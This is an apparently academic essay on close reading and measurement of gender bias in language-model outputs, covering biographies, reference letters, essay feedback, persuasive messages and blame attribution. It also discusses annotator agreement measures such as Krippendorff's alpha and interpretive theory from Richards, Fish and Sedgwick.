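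### More women, described differently

Counts can conflict with each other as well as with readers' judgments. A model can do very well on the simplest count, how many women appear, but less well on a count of the words that describe them. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 for short biographies and character sketches of people in 63 occupations. The prompts didn't mention gender. Software worked out each person's gender from pronouns and titles such as "Mr.", and was more than 99% accurate on texts where the gender was known.

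Women were the majority on average, even in occupations that mostly employ men in the United States. In the first version of the paper, Mickel and colleagues noted exceptions among manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter, where the share of women had hardly changed. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) found a similar majority in stories from ten models, where women typically made up 65% to over 80% of the characters.

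This differs greatly from the animal stories that Finkley, Li and Walsh collected, in which 2.2% of the animals were feminine. Before their experiment, Finkley and colleagues suspected that companies correct their models for stories about doctors and flight attendants but not bears. The contrast fits that suspicion, though the companies have not confirmed it.

To find out how the women were described, Mickel and colleagues generated texts until they had at least a hundred about women and a hundred about men for each occupation and prompt. They left out occupations in which either gender made up less than a tenth of the texts. For each remaining occupation, they found the words that were significantly more common for one gender and removed the pronouns. They repeated this for texts whose prompts explicitly asked for a woman or a man.

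Next they measured whether the two sets of words resembled each other. Their method represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. For a set of words *S* and a reference set *T*, the distance is the average gap between each word in *S* and its nearest neighbour in *T*:

$$D(S,T)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\min_{t\in T} d(s,t)$$

The bias score compares the distances to two reference sets, *F* from prompts that asked for a woman and *M* from prompts that asked for a man:

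$$\text{score}(S)=D(S,F)-D(S,M)$$

Suppose the words typical of female engineers are on average 0.40 from *F* and 0.55 from *M*. The score is then −0.15. The negative sign means that when the model makes an engineer female without being asked to, it describes her much as it would if someone had asked for a woman.

In every occupation and model that Mickel and colleagues could test, the score was negative for women and positive for men, so the models wrote different biographies for women and men in the same occupation. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the share of women rose, which would look like an improvement to anyone counting only women, but the descriptions also moved closer to the gendered reference sets.

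Mickel and colleagues also sorted the gendered words into 1,500 clusters of related words. They had included only words that already differed by gender in some occupation, so it is unsurprising that 1,346 of the clusters were at least 50% more common for one gender. The clusters that recurred across occupations are more informative. Those containing "empathy", "yoga", "inspire", "awards", "diversity" and "advocate" were associated with women, and one containing "sports" and "basketball" was associated with men.

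For example, when the prompt specified a male software engineer, the distinctive words in the first version of the paper included "java", "databases", "startup" and "cycling". For a woman, they included "algorithms" and "tensorflow", but also "imposter", "syndrome", "stereotypes" and "perseverance". Both characters are competent engineers, but the man's words suggest a job and a hobby, while many of the woman's suggest the experience of being a woman in that job.

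Judging whether this is harmful takes interpretation as well as counting. A word list for agency might well count "awards" and "perseverance" in women's favor. Mickel and colleagues object that stories about inspiring women who succeed by their own efforts draw attention away from the obstacles they face, much as Bonil and colleagues objected to resilient Black heroines. The objection is strong when nearly every woman gets such a story. But "startup" and "entrepreneurial", which were typical of the men, also celebrate individual effort, and a biography that mentions imposter syndrome and stereotypes at least acknowledges some of the obstacles.

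In the first version of the paper, Mickel and colleagues found that family words were distinctive of men in more occupations than they were of women, contrary to the stereotype. They suggested that the companies might have corrected for it. Their list of family words includes "wife", "children" and "married". It would match both a biography that ends with a man going home to his wife and children and one about a man who gave up his job to look after them.

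## What does close reading add for letters, feedback and advice?

Most close readings of model output are of fiction, but people also ask chatbots for reference letters, comments on essays and advice about quarrels. These texts have no plot, so a reader can't ask who gets rescued or how the ending changes the beginning. They do affect people's decisions, such as whom an employer interviews or what a student rewrites.

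In any of these texts, a close reader can ask what the wording takes for granted, such as that someone needs help. Other questions depend on the kind of text. In a letter, the reader looks for hedges and for praise that raises doubt. In feedback, the reader checks whether one student gets orders where another would get a choice, and in advice, whether one person gets more blame than another for the same behaviour.

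### Reference letters

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, tested reference letters by ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, for gender differences in vocabulary, style and the details that the models made up. In their best-known example, ChatGPT described Kelly as warm and likable, and Joseph as a natural leader and role model.

In *What's in a Name?*, Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024) also studied letters written by ChatGPT. According to the review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, they found more agentic words in letters for men and more communal language in letters for women.

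The newer *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) found a clear gender gap only when the prompt was biased. A model wrote essays about people from their biographies, and software classified each sentence as agentic or not. With a neutral prompt, the share of agentic sentences was 61.0% for men and 59.1% for women, a difference that could be due to chance. With a biased prompt, the share fell sharply for women and hardly changed for men.

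Research on letters written by people suggests also looking for doubt raisers, which are remarks that weaken a recommendation, often while sounding like praise. *Why so Few, Still?* gives the example "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid." It describes a study of applicants for assistant professorships in which letters for women contained more doubt raisers than letters for men, even after the researchers accounted for applicants' productivity. A single doubt raiser in an otherwise positive letter lowered readers' ratings of the applicant's competence. An average over hundreds of words could easily hide such a remark.

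People have to interpret each doubt raiser before they can count it. *Differences in the Portrayal of Female and Male Scientists* reports one every 4.9 lines in chemistry textbook passages about Marie Curie, and one every 18.8 lines in passages about Linus Pauling. One of those about Curie is that she worked in an "old shed", which could just as well make her discoveries more impressive. Most of those about Pauling are caveats about his electronegativity scale, which arguably cast more doubt on his science than the shed does on Curie's.

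Here is an invented example. Suppose a model gets the same facts about two applicants for a research job, with only the name and pronouns changed, and writes these letters:

> Daniel worked in my laboratory for three years. He is bright, careful and reliable. He ran our best experiment and now teaches statistics to new students. His talks are excellent, and he handles questions well. I recommend him warmly.

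> Anna worked in my laboratory for three years. She is bright, careful and reliable. She ran our best experiment and no longer needs help with statistics. Her talks are excellent when she has prepared well. I recommend her warmly.

Each letter has 39 words, of which eight are positive ("bright", "careful", "reliable", "best", "excellent", "well", "recommend" and "warmly"). Neither contains a hedge such as "perhaps".

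"No longer needs help with statistics" presupposes that Anna used to need help. That is true of nearly everyone who can do statistics, presumably including Daniel. The remark hurts Anna because her referee apparently thought the help worth mentioning. Referees seldom criticise anyone openly, so employers look for hints, and this one suggests that she needed a lot of help. "Excellent when she has prepared well" implies that she sometimes hasn't. Adding "as she always has" would cancel the implication, but the letter moves on to the recommendation.

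The model had the same facts about both applicants, so it added the doubts about Anna itself. A person who wrote the same letter might have been describing her honestly. Someone using the model to recommend a real Anna might sign the letter without noticing the doubts, because every sentence sounds kind. An auditor who did notice them could add "no longer needs" to a word list, but the next letter might contain "has really grown in confidence", which the list would miss.

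### Feedback on student essays

Du and colleagues combined measurement with reading. They asked six models for feedback on 600 essays by school students. In one experiment, they swapped gendered words in the essays, such as "he" and "she". In the other, they left the essays unchanged and told the models that the student was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

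They measured how much each change altered the meaning of the feedback, using distances like those Mickel and colleagues calculated between words. Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback of all six models by a small to medium amount, but changing female words to male ones made no reliable difference. The information about the student affected only GPT-5 mini (slightly), GPT-4o mini (moderately) and Llama 3 8B (strongly).

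These distances show that the feedback changed, but not how it changed or whether it got worse. Some of the change may not be about gender. The Seagoing Cowboys, the subject of several essays, were real people who took livestock to Europe by ship after the Second World War. Changing them to "Seagoing Cowgirls", as Du and colleagues did in one example, puts a factual mistake into the essay.

Two researchers then read samples from GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B. They found that the feedback for girls was warmer and more personal, but also more directive. Emily got instructions such as "Avoid overly complex sentences", while John got more suggestions worded with "could". Du and colleagues worry that models might coach boys towards independence and girls towards compliance.

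Their counts only weakly support this interpretation. In 50 samples from GPT-4o mini, the rate of expressions that support a student's autonomy was 28.0 per 100 words for John, 27.1 for Emily and 25.5 for Alex. The gap between the boy and the girl is smaller than that between the girl and the student whose gender the prompt left open. The samples also came from the feedback that differed most, so they show what the difference can look like but not how common it is.

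Grammar can mislead here too. One of the comments to John that Du and colleagues present as supportive begins "You could have used", which points out a missed opportunity rather than offering him a choice.

Counting pronouns showed a much larger difference. When Du and colleagues changed the male words in essays to female ones, the rate of "you" and "your" in Llama's feedback rose from 8.5 to 15.8 per 100 words. The excerpts suggest that the rate rose because Llama addressed the student directly more often. For an original essay, Llama wrote that "The student demonstrates a basic understanding of writing conventions", as if reporting to a teacher. For an essay with female words, it told the student "you've done a fantastic job".

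This difference could be unfair to either gender, because one student misses out on encouragement and the other on a frank assessment. It's unclear whether Llama was responding to the student's gender, since the swap changed the people in the essay and not its author.

A reply can also treat the user as someone who needs help. Van Koevering and Field print two replies to requests for an email about a mid-year review. "Compose an email" produced the email, while "Let's compose an email together" produced an offer to help, a suggestion to "begin with a basic structure" and then a draft. They present the second reply as the one in simpler language. A reader would also notice that the model seems to have taken "together" literally and started coaching the user, which some users might find condescending and others might want.

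### Messages that try to persuade

Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, asked 13 models to write to women and men. They used 150 requests for personal messages, such as asking a "female coworker" or "male coworker" to swap lunch shifts, and 150 for political arguments aimed at a female or male audience. GPT-4o compared the two texts in each pair on 19 features, including affection, directness and appeals to logic.

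Texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite and emotional, while texts for men tended to be more direct, practical and logical. The differences were small. In the personal messages, they averaged roughly 0.1 to 0.2 points per feature on a scale from −3 to 3.

Simple word counts showed part of the pattern. In Llama 3.3's political arguments, "family" appeared 62 times for women and 32 times for men, "freedom" 14 times for women and 35 for men, and "innovation" twice for women and 27 times for men.

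The counts don't show how these words are used in the arguments. Llama's argument to women against a carbon tax includes the line "As a woman, you understand the importance of budgeting" and later mentions making ends meet for "your family". This presupposes that the reader has a family to budget for and that she understands money because she is a woman. The version for men includes a warning about job losses in "male-dominated industries", which also presupposes that people care most about their own gender. But the prompt asked for an argument aimed at women or men, and a human speechwriter might have done the same.

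The personal messages are a fairer test, because "female friend" only identifies the recipient. In a message about a charity, Llama told a woman, "Your generosity and compassion will make a real difference". It told a man that his contribution "would bring real change", and asked whether he would "consider supporting" the cause. A count of positive words would miss that "will" treats her donation as settled, whereas "would" and "consider" leave the decision to him.

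One pair isn't enough to show that Llama generally does this. In another pair, which asks a teacher to hold a class outdoors, both versions use "would", and the man gets the more deferential request, ending in "sir". Counting "will" and "would" in all 150 pairs would be an easy check, but someone had to read a pair closely to think of counting them.

It is hard to say which gender is worse off, because women get fewer reasons, men get less warmth, and Pauli and colleagues didn't test which style persuades people better. Their human annotators saw the same overall pattern as GPT-4o, though they often disagreed about individual pairs.

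### Who gets the blame

Advice about conflicts provides the clearest evidence of bias against men. For *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) created 1,298 first-person accounts of bad behaviour, such as listening to a partner's private recordings. They sent ten models two versions of each account, one beginning with "I am a man" and the other with "I am a woman". Gemini 3 Pro counted the condemning and sympathetic expressions in each reply and recorded who got the blame.

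In conflicts between partners, the average model put the full blame on the narrator in 83% of cases when the narrator was a man and 60% when the narrator was a woman. Replies to men also contained about three more condemning expressions. In public disputes the figures were closer, at 69% for men and 63% for women. Gemini, which judged the replies, had information about the narrator's gender and could have been biased. But when three people compared 200 pairs of replies without being told the narrator's gender, their majority verdicts matched Gemini's about 80% of the time.

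In the result for couples, the models may also have been reacting to the gender of the person who was wronged, because changing the narrator from a man to a woman also changed the girlfriend to a boyfriend. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separated the effects of the two people's genders. They had GPT-4o rewrite 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, with a version of each dispute for all four combinations of genders.

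Across four models, making the narrator a woman lowered the odds of blame by between 9% and 52%, while making the other person a woman multiplied them by between 2.7 and 9.2. Changing one person's gender altered only 5% to 19% of verdicts, but 64% to 73% of those changes favoured women. Much of the gap that Si and colleagues found in couples may therefore come from protectiveness towards women, and a smaller part from harshness towards men as such.

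Counting verdicts is enough to detect a bias this large, but close reading can show what the lenient replies assume about women. In one of Si and colleagues' public disputes, a truck driver on a cliff road blocks another driver and gets past by pretending to be too shaken to reverse. Kimi 2.5's reply to the male driver included the sentence "The manipulation is a problem," while its reply to the female driver credited her with "a masterclass in de-escalation under pressure".

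A tally would correctly record this as bias against the man. But the praise for the woman is also condescending, because it depends on a stereotype. Kimi wrote that she was "a woman alone in a massive rig" who triggered people's protective instincts, and that she had let the other driver "be the hero". It also described her as "visibly shaking", although she had said she faked the distress. Sharma and colleagues note that favourable treatment of women overlaps with what psychologists call benevolent sexism, which idealises women while treating them as dependent and in need of care.

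Close reading can also make a pair of replies look less biased. In another of Si and colleagues' examples, a driver orders someone with a wide load to move aside in a narrow passage. GPT-5.4 told the man that he came across as "entitled, not professional", and its reply to the woman contains nothing so harsh. But the reply to the man ends by conceding that he wasn't wrong to be annoyed, while the reply to the woman ends by calling her "likely in the wrong". A reader could reasonably call either reply harsher.

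## Do independent readers agree, and how is agreement measured?

Two people who separately read the story of Mina and the lamb could agree in several ways. Both might underline "fetched the lamb too" or put the story in a category such as "a man ends the danger". If they also read Milo's story, both might judge that Milo has more agency than Mina, or conclude that the two stories treat courage as a mistake in a girl and a good start in a boy.

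Readers who agree about one of these may disagree about the others. Two readers can both pick Milo's story, one because he finds his own way home and the other because he gets a bigger boat. They can also reach the same interpretation from different passages, which if anything makes that interpretation more convincing.

Agreement is easiest to score when readers choose categories or make comparisons, because they all pick from the same few answers. Muthukumarana and colleagues scored their annotators' agreement on comparisons of bedtime stories. Agreement on passages is harder to score, since one reader may underline a word and another the whole sentence. *A shared task for the digital humanities* (2019), a project on marking stories within stories, used a score called gamma that treats overlapping passages as closer than separate ones. There is no standard score for agreement on whole interpretations.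 A researcher could ask readers to write down their interpretations separately, then ask other people whether any two make the same argument.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest score for a category is the percentage of stories on which two readers give the same answer. But two people who answered at random would also match some of the time, and how often depends on how common each answer is. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

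$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

D_o is the observed disagreement, the share of stories on which the readers differ. D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, which is how often two answers would differ if drawn at random from all the readers' answers. Alpha is 1 when the readers agree perfectly, 0 when they disagree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they disagree more often than that.

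Suppose two readers answer two yes-or-no questions about the same 20 stories:

| | Does a man end the danger? | Does the narrator mock a woman? |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 8 | 0 |
| Both say no | 7 | 18 |
| They split | 5 | 2 |
| Percentage agreement | 75% | 90% |
| Alpha | 0.51 | −0.03 |

On the question about danger, the readers split on 5 of 20 stories, so D_o is 0.25. The hat contains 40 answers, 21 yes and 19 no. The chance of drawing a yes and then a no, or a no and then a yes, is

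$$D_e = \frac{21}{40}\times\frac{19}{39} + \frac{19}{40}\times\frac{21}{39} = 0.512$$

Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.512, or 0.51. The readers disagreed about half as often as chance would predict.

The readers agreed more often on the question about mockery, yet alpha is slightly below zero. Their pooled answers contain 38 noes and only 2 yeses, so the disagreement expected by chance, D_e, is just 0.097. The observed disagreement is 0.10, because they split on 2 of 20 stories. Two people who nearly always say no will nearly always agree, even if neither has read the stories. Only shared yeses could show that they noticed the same thing, and these readers never said yes to the same story.

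That doesn't prove they are bad readers, because a single answer can change alpha a lot when a category is rare. If one of them had also said yes to the story the other flagged, they would have had one joint yes, 18 joint noes and one split, and alpha would have been 0.65. Researchers interested in something rare need more examples of it, which they can get by reading more stories or by choosing stories likely to contain it. If they choose stories this way, alpha describes agreement on those stories and may be quite different for ordinary ones.

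Cohen's kappa also corrects for chance agreement, but it estimates chance from how often each reader gave each answer, while alpha pools the readers' answers. On the mockery question, kappa is −0.05 if each reader said yes once, and 0 if one reader said yes twice and the other never did. Alpha is the same in both cases. Basic kappa compares two readers who have judged every story, while alpha also works with more readers and with missing answers. Both have weighted versions for scales such as 1 to 5.

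Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. These thresholds are conventions, and a researcher can tolerate more disagreement when checking whether a model ever writes a certain kind of story than when estimating how often it does.

### Two reviewers and 34 questions

*Neutral Is Not Unbiased* (Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni, 2025) reports agreement scores for a method close to that of Bonil and colleagues. Its method is a scoring sheet based on critical discourse analysis, which examines how a text's wording and framing support unequal relations between groups.

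They wrote 100 short scenarios in which two people share work. In one, Avery and Harlow run a hairdressing salon. Avery cuts and colours hair, while Harlow handles appointments, supplies and money. All the names are about equally common for women and men. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered five questions about each scenario, such as what explains the division of roles and which two Hollywood actors should play the pair. Other versions of each scenario added the characters' genders, or their genders and ages.

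Two reviewers, one from inside the project and one from outside, scored 1,500 answers to the first 20 scenarios. The answers covered three versions of the scenarios: a neutral one, one in which the first character was a woman and the second a man, and one in which the woman was also younger and the man older. The reviewers scored each answer on 34 items, from 1 (not present) to 5 (strongly present), so each had 51,000 scores to give.

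This table shows how much the average scores changed from the neutral version:

| Part of the scoring sheet | Gender added: reviewer 1 | Gender added: reviewer 2 | Gender and age added: reviewer 1 | Gender and age added: reviewer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual features, such as word choice and presupposition (9 items) | −0.01 | +0.05 | −0.03 | +0.10 |
| Discursive practice, such as presenting roles as natural (8 items) | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
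| Social practice, such as who gets agency (10 items) | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Overall bias and impact (7 items) | +0.19 | +0.34 | +0.38 | +0.75 |

Adding gender barely changed the textual scores but raised the social and overall ones. Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni conclude that the bias lies more in deeper framing than in surface wording. If they are right, word counts would miss this kind of bias.

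The scoring items may explain part of the rise. The overall section includes items on the strength of age bias and on whether bias intensifies when gender and age combine. When an answer is about two people of no stated age, reviewers have little reason to score these items highly, so adding ages was likely to raise the scores whatever the model wrote. In the social section, reviewers also rated whether the text resists stereotypes. Unless the researchers reversed that item's scale, resisting stereotypes would have raised a model's bias score.

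The flat textual scores are also a problem for close readers, who are supposed to trace every claim about framing to particular words. An average over nine items could hide a change in one of them, such as presupposition. But if the wording didn't change, it is unclear what the reviewers were responding to, apart from the words "he" and "she".

The reviewers' agreement was modest. When Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni compared how far the two reviewers' scores had moved on each item, the rank correlation was 0.39 for gender alone and 0.57 for gender with age. The scores moved in the same direction in about 55% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. That figure is uncertain because one of the paper's tables lists five changes as disagreements in direction, although both reviewers' scores increased.

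Correlation is also a lenient test of agreement, because it would be perfect even if one reviewer saw exactly twice as much change as the other on every item. In Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni's study, the second reviewer did see about twice as much change as the first when gender and age were both added. The difference between reviewers affected the conclusions. For gender alone, one reviewer found a statistically reliable rise in only two models, while the other found it in all five.

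The two reviewers agreed more about which models changed most. Their rankings of the five models by rise in total score were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.90 for gender and 0.80 for gender with age. The correlation was only 0.10 for overall bias, the section where scores rose most. Both reviewers thought overall bias had increased, but they disagreed about which models had increased most. With only five models, however, moving one or two in the ranking changes these correlations considerably.

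The researchers also counted positive adjectives. Averaged across the different versions, every model used more of them for the second character, who is a man in the main gendered version. Being second, or having the kind of job that the scenarios gave to the second person, seems to explain this gap at least as well as gender does. Four of the five models already favoured the second character in the neutral version. Across all five, the average gap was 0.13 adjectives before the scenarios included gender and 0.12 after the second character became a man.

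The same problem affects one of the interpretations. In a more detailed reading, one reviewer concluded that Llama's casting for the neutral scenarios consistently put men in leading roles and women in supporting ones. The published list of actors suggests a simpler pattern based on the order of the characters. Llama proposed only women for the first character in 18 of the 20 scenarios, and in 16 of them Emma Stone was among its suggestions. For the second character, it proposed men in 11 scenarios and women in 9. Nobody had checked whether order mattered, and a second reader looking for the same stereotypes might well have missed the pattern too.

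### What happened when Richards asked his students

In I. A. Richards's experiment at Cambridge in the 1920s, the basis of *Practical Criticism*, some four hundred students could write whatever they liked about thirteen poems, and they disagreed at least as much as the reviewers did. The scoring sheet therefore may not explain the reviewers' disagreements.

Richards handed out four unsigned poems at a time, hinting only that they might be a mixed lot. The students had a week to write anonymous comments. He asked them to record how many separate times they had read each poem, and few reported fewer than four. About 60% of the audience returned comments, so the responses probably came from the keener students. According to the University of Cambridge's *Introduction to Practical Criticism*, he wanted students to concentrate on the words on the page and set aside beliefs they had picked up about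 a text.

He sorted the comments by whether they were favourable. These are six of the thirteen results:

| Poem | Favourable | Unfavourable | Non-committal |
|---|---|---|---|
| J. D. C. Pellew, "The Temple" | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| G. H. Luce, a poem about a cloud | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| Gerard Manley Hopkins, "Spring and Fall" | 31% | 59% | 10% |
| John Donne, "At the round earth's imagined corners" | 30% | 42% | 28% |
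| D. H. Lawrence, "Piano" | 19% | 66% | 15% |
| Henry Wadsworth Longfellow, "In the Churchyard at Cambridge" | 5% | 92% | 3% |

Richards warned that the percentages were rough. Still, more than 60% of the students took the same side on only two poems, Lawrence's and Longfellow's. Two students picked at random would have given the same verdict on Luce's poem about a third of the time, the rate expected from guessing among three answers. Pellew's poem, which few people now remember, was more popular than Donne's or Hopkins's.

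Students who reached the same verdict could have incompatible reasons. Two admired the rhythm of the same lines by Philip James Bailey, but one heard "a gentle motion" and the other heard words almost tumbling over each other. A score based only on verdicts would count this as agreement.

Richards thought many of the disagreements were mistakes. He was most struck by how often fairly good readers couldn't make out a poem's plain sense. He listed nine other difficulties, including irrelevant personal memories, fixed ideas about what poetry should be, and "stock responses", which are reactions the reader already had prepared and the poem merely triggers. Stock responses should worry anyone who reads for bias, because someone who has read a great deal about passive heroines may see one on very little evidence.

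He also noticed that a student could be perceptive about one poem and miss the point of the next, so passing a test on practice stories doesn't guarantee that a reader will read the others well. He partly blamed tiredness, and suspected that even four poems a week were too many. By that standard, giving 34 scores to each of 1,500 answers leaves little room for close reading.

Richards decided which comments in the experiment were misreadings and chose which extracts to print, a weakness that any study of readers can have. He admitted leaving out many of the vague, undecided comments because they were dull to read, so the disagreements in *Practical Criticism* look sharper than they were.

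### Does a finding need agreement?

Researchers who want to count something in texts, or train software to find it, usually say that independent readers need to agree on where it appears. If two trained people can't agree on which stories contain a rescue, a claim that 40% of them do has little meaning.

Thomas, Gius and colleagues (2016), in *From Order to Order Switch*, took this approach to flashbacks and flashforwards in short stories. Two annotators agreed on 90% of the annotations, a figure not corrected for chance. Reaching this level required an extra round of work, in which they first marked the stories that characters tell, because it makes no sense to ask whether an event in one of those stories comes before or after an event in the main plot.

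Thomas and colleagues doubted that annotators could reach high agreement about free indirect discourse, in which a narrator gives a character's thoughts without adding "she thought". An example is "Clara stared at the pump. She would never understand machines." Readers have to decide whether the second sentence is Clara's low opinion of herself or the narrator's opinion of her, and the text clearly endorses a stereotype only if the opinion is the narrator's. Requiring high agreement could therefore exclude some of the passages where implicit bias is most likely to go unnoticed.

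A majority vote could also overrule a minority who are right. Judith Fetterley's objection to "Rip Van Winkle" would probably have lost a vote among readers who were used to laughing at the nagging wife. Her argument depends on what a woman is expected to laugh at in the story, not on how many people had noticed this before her.

Researchers who need readers to agree can apparently still use complex categories if they explain them with clear examples. In *A shared task for the digital humanities*, eight teams each wrote instructions for marking stories within stories. The team that wrote each set, another team and some student assistants then applied it to the same eight texts. The set that produced the highest agreement used a fairly simple concept. The set with the second-highest agreement used a complex one and explained it with many worked examples. That set won the competition overall,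 after the teams had also judged how useful and how faithful to theory each set was.

### Learning from disagreement

Other researchers regard disagreement as evidence. Gius and Jacke (2017), in *The Hermeneutic Profit of Annotation*, studied passages in short stories that annotators had labelled differently, and found four causes. They consider only one of them, ambiguity in the text, a legitimate reason to go on disagreeing. A diagram of their procedure in Gius (2020), in *Data and Annotation in Literary Studies*, includes a response to each cause. Here it is with examples from stories discussed earlier:

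| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | A reader overlooks that Mina's uncle fetched the lamb. | Correct the label. |
| Unclear definition | One reader counts ringing a bell for Milo as a rescue and the other doesn't. | Rewrite the definition. |
| A different earlier judgement | The readers disagree about whether "she was brave" is the narrator's opinion or Mina's own, and so about whether the narrator praises her. | Settle whose opinion it is first, if possible. |
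| Ambiguous text | A rescued woman's eyes "often searched the woods". She may want to leave, or she may be watching for the villain. | Keep both labels and record why. |

This is more useful than a single score, because an alpha of 0.51 could come from any mixture of the four. The readers need more time if most of the disagreements are mistakes, but more time won't help if most are ambiguities, which show that the stories can be read in more than one way.

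Research on bias needs a fifth row, for readers who agree about what Mina's story conveys but judge it by different norms. Revising the codebook won't resolve that disagreement unless the new version requires everyone to adopt one norm. It's better to ask readers separately what the story conveys and whether that is bad, and to report agreement on each question.

Some researchers in language technology keep every annotator's label instead of only the majority verdict, an approach known as perspectivism. Suppose five women and five men read a chatbot's reply to a woman asking for help with an email. Six find it friendly, and four, all of them women, find it condescending. A majority vote would record the reply as friendly and omit the fact that only women found it condescending. If gender had nothing to do with it, the chance that all four dissenters would be women is about 1 in 42.

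A careless label can be mistaken for a difference in perspective. If one of the four had misread the reply, keeping her label would add an error to the data, so researchers still need to check for mistakes before they preserve a disagreement.

### Can an interpretation be sound if nobody repeats it?

Bonil and colleagues reject exact replication, citing the linguist Jack Grieve. He argues that studies of language may fail to replicate because social life varies, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean the work was poor. They also follow Joseph Maxwell, who wrote in 1992 that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from data rather than to the method. On this view, a critic should ask whether a reading is plausible and coherent given its context.

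This is partly right. Wimsatt and Beardsley's case for an earthquake in Donne's poem rests on the poem's wording, and polling other critics would not make it more persuasive. But Grieve's point about changing social conditions applies better to collecting new texts than to rereading old ones. Bonil and colleagues' 82 stories stay the same, so a second person could read them. That person would bring a different background, but it would be useful to know which of the three themes they also found.

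In practice, the researchers did want some kind of check, and they report that people other than the main analyst validated the whole analysis. They say this made it more reliable and less prone to one person's bias, but they don't describe what those people did. A colleague who finds a finished analysis convincing supports it much less than one who reads the stories first and identifies ancestry and resilience as themes without prompting.

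Even independent agreement may show less than it seems to. In *Is There a Text in This Class?* (1980), the critic Stanley Fish described a classroom experiment. He had left a list of linguists' surnames on the blackboard as a reading assignment. His next class was studying seventeenth-century religious poetry, and he told them the list was a poem of that kind. They interpreted it with ease. "Jacobs" suggested Jacob's ladder to heaven, and "Thorne" the crown of thorns.

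Fish concluded that readers agree because they belong to the same interpretive community, a group that has learned the same ways of making sense of texts. Two people trained to look for rescues, or for Christian symbols, will find the same ones. If he is right, a high alpha among three feminist critics, or among three engineers, partly reflects how they were educated.

His argument doesn't mean that all readings are equal. The students' teacher had told them they were looking at a religious poem, and they could have found out that they weren't. People from different communities also manage to convince each other. A parent who sees nothing wrong with Mina's story can still come to accept the reading of "too", because that reading depends on ordinary English. Agreement between readers with different training is therefore better evidence than agreement between colleagues.

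How much agreement is needed depends on the claim. A study that reports how often heroines need rescuing should first show that separate readers identify the same rescues. An interpretation of one story can be judged by the evidence it cites, though a second reader may notice a passage that counts against it. If a study claims that a text insults a particular group, disagreement between readers inside and outside that group may be the main finding.

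### Choosing readers and keeping them apart

Fish's argument is a reason to recruit readers who have learned to read in different ways. For bedtime stories, that might mean parents, primary-school teachers and literary critics, of different ages and genders. A study should include several of each, since one parent's disagreement can't show whether parents in general read a story differently.

Readers need practice material before they annotate the stories being studied. Reiter (2017), in *How to Develop Annotation Guidelines*, recommends starting with people who know the theory behind the categories. They should all annotate the same text separately, compare their answers, revise the instructions and repeat. Examples from real texts are usually better than invented ones, and annotators should be able to attach comments to their labels so that they can explain their choices later.

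Reiter also warns against unwritten rules. During training, a team may agree in conversation that ringing a bell counts as a rescue. If nobody adds this to the codebook, agreement within the team will rise, but a newcomer with the same codebook will label the story differently. A team can check for this by giving the finished codebook to new people and measuring how well they agree with the original team.

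Once the real reading starts, readers shouldn't see each other's answers. They also shouldn't know which model wrote a story or what result the researcher hopes for, because a person asked to find sexism may read it into a story, much as Fish's students read a poem into a list of names on the blackboard. Mixing in stories by human writers helps to hide the purpose. Readers will usually see whether the hero is a girl or a boy, but they don't need to know whether the prompt mentioned a son or a daughter. They also need small batches and plenty of time.

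Close readers who write interpretations instead of applying categories can also work separately. Each can write a page of argument with quotations before seeing the others' pages, much as Richards's students wrote their comments before he lectured on them. They can then reply to the passage that best supports an opposing view.

Discussion is most useful after everyone has submitted an answer. Reiter finds it more informative than counting disagreements, especially in the early rounds, because annotators can explain what they were thinking. He advises dealing with one issue at a time and letting people correct their own slips. If a discussion changes a definition, annotators may have to relabel stories they have finished.

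In the final round, the researcher should calculate alpha before the readers discuss their answers, because afterwards it would partly reflect who argues best or who is senior. The analysis can still include later corrections, but the original answers should stay on record beside them, along with the passage that prompted each change.

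## How can a shared reading still be wrong, and what would show it?

Three feminist critics could all conclude that Mina's story treats courage as a mistake in a girl, and all be wrong because each had learned to expect a passive heroine. Stanley Fish's students found religious symbolism in a list of surnames, and they were not unusually gullible. According to the summary *Fish 1980*, he repeated the exercise at universities around the world and always got the same result.

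### Suspicion as a habit

Literary critics have a version of this worry that starts from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's phrase "hermeneutics of suspicion" (hermeneutics is the theory of interpretation). Ricoeur applied it to Marx, Nietzsche and Freud, who all thought that people's conscious beliefs conceal something else, such as a class interest or a repressed wish. Sedgwick (1997), in *Paranoid Reading and Reparative Reading*, points out that he was describing one way of interpreting among several, but she thought American critics had come to treat it as compulsory.

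Sedgwick called the habit "paranoid", though she didn't mean that suspicious critics were deluded. A paranoid reader looks for bad news everywhere to avoid being surprised by it. Such a reading relies on what the psychologist Silvan Tomkins called a strong theory, one that explains a huge range of things with a single formula. A strong theory can become circular. Sedgwick's example is D. A. Miller's *The Novel and the Police*, a book she admired. Its main argument, in her summary, is that everything can be understood as an aspect of imprisonment, and therefore imprisonment is everywhere. A critic who reasons in this circle may experience it as "a triumphant advance toward truth".

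A strong theory of sexism could work the same way on bedtime stories, so that no story could count against it. A reader who holds the theory could see a heroine who needs rescuing as weak, one who rescues herself as having had to manage without help, and one who never gets into trouble as an impossible ideal.

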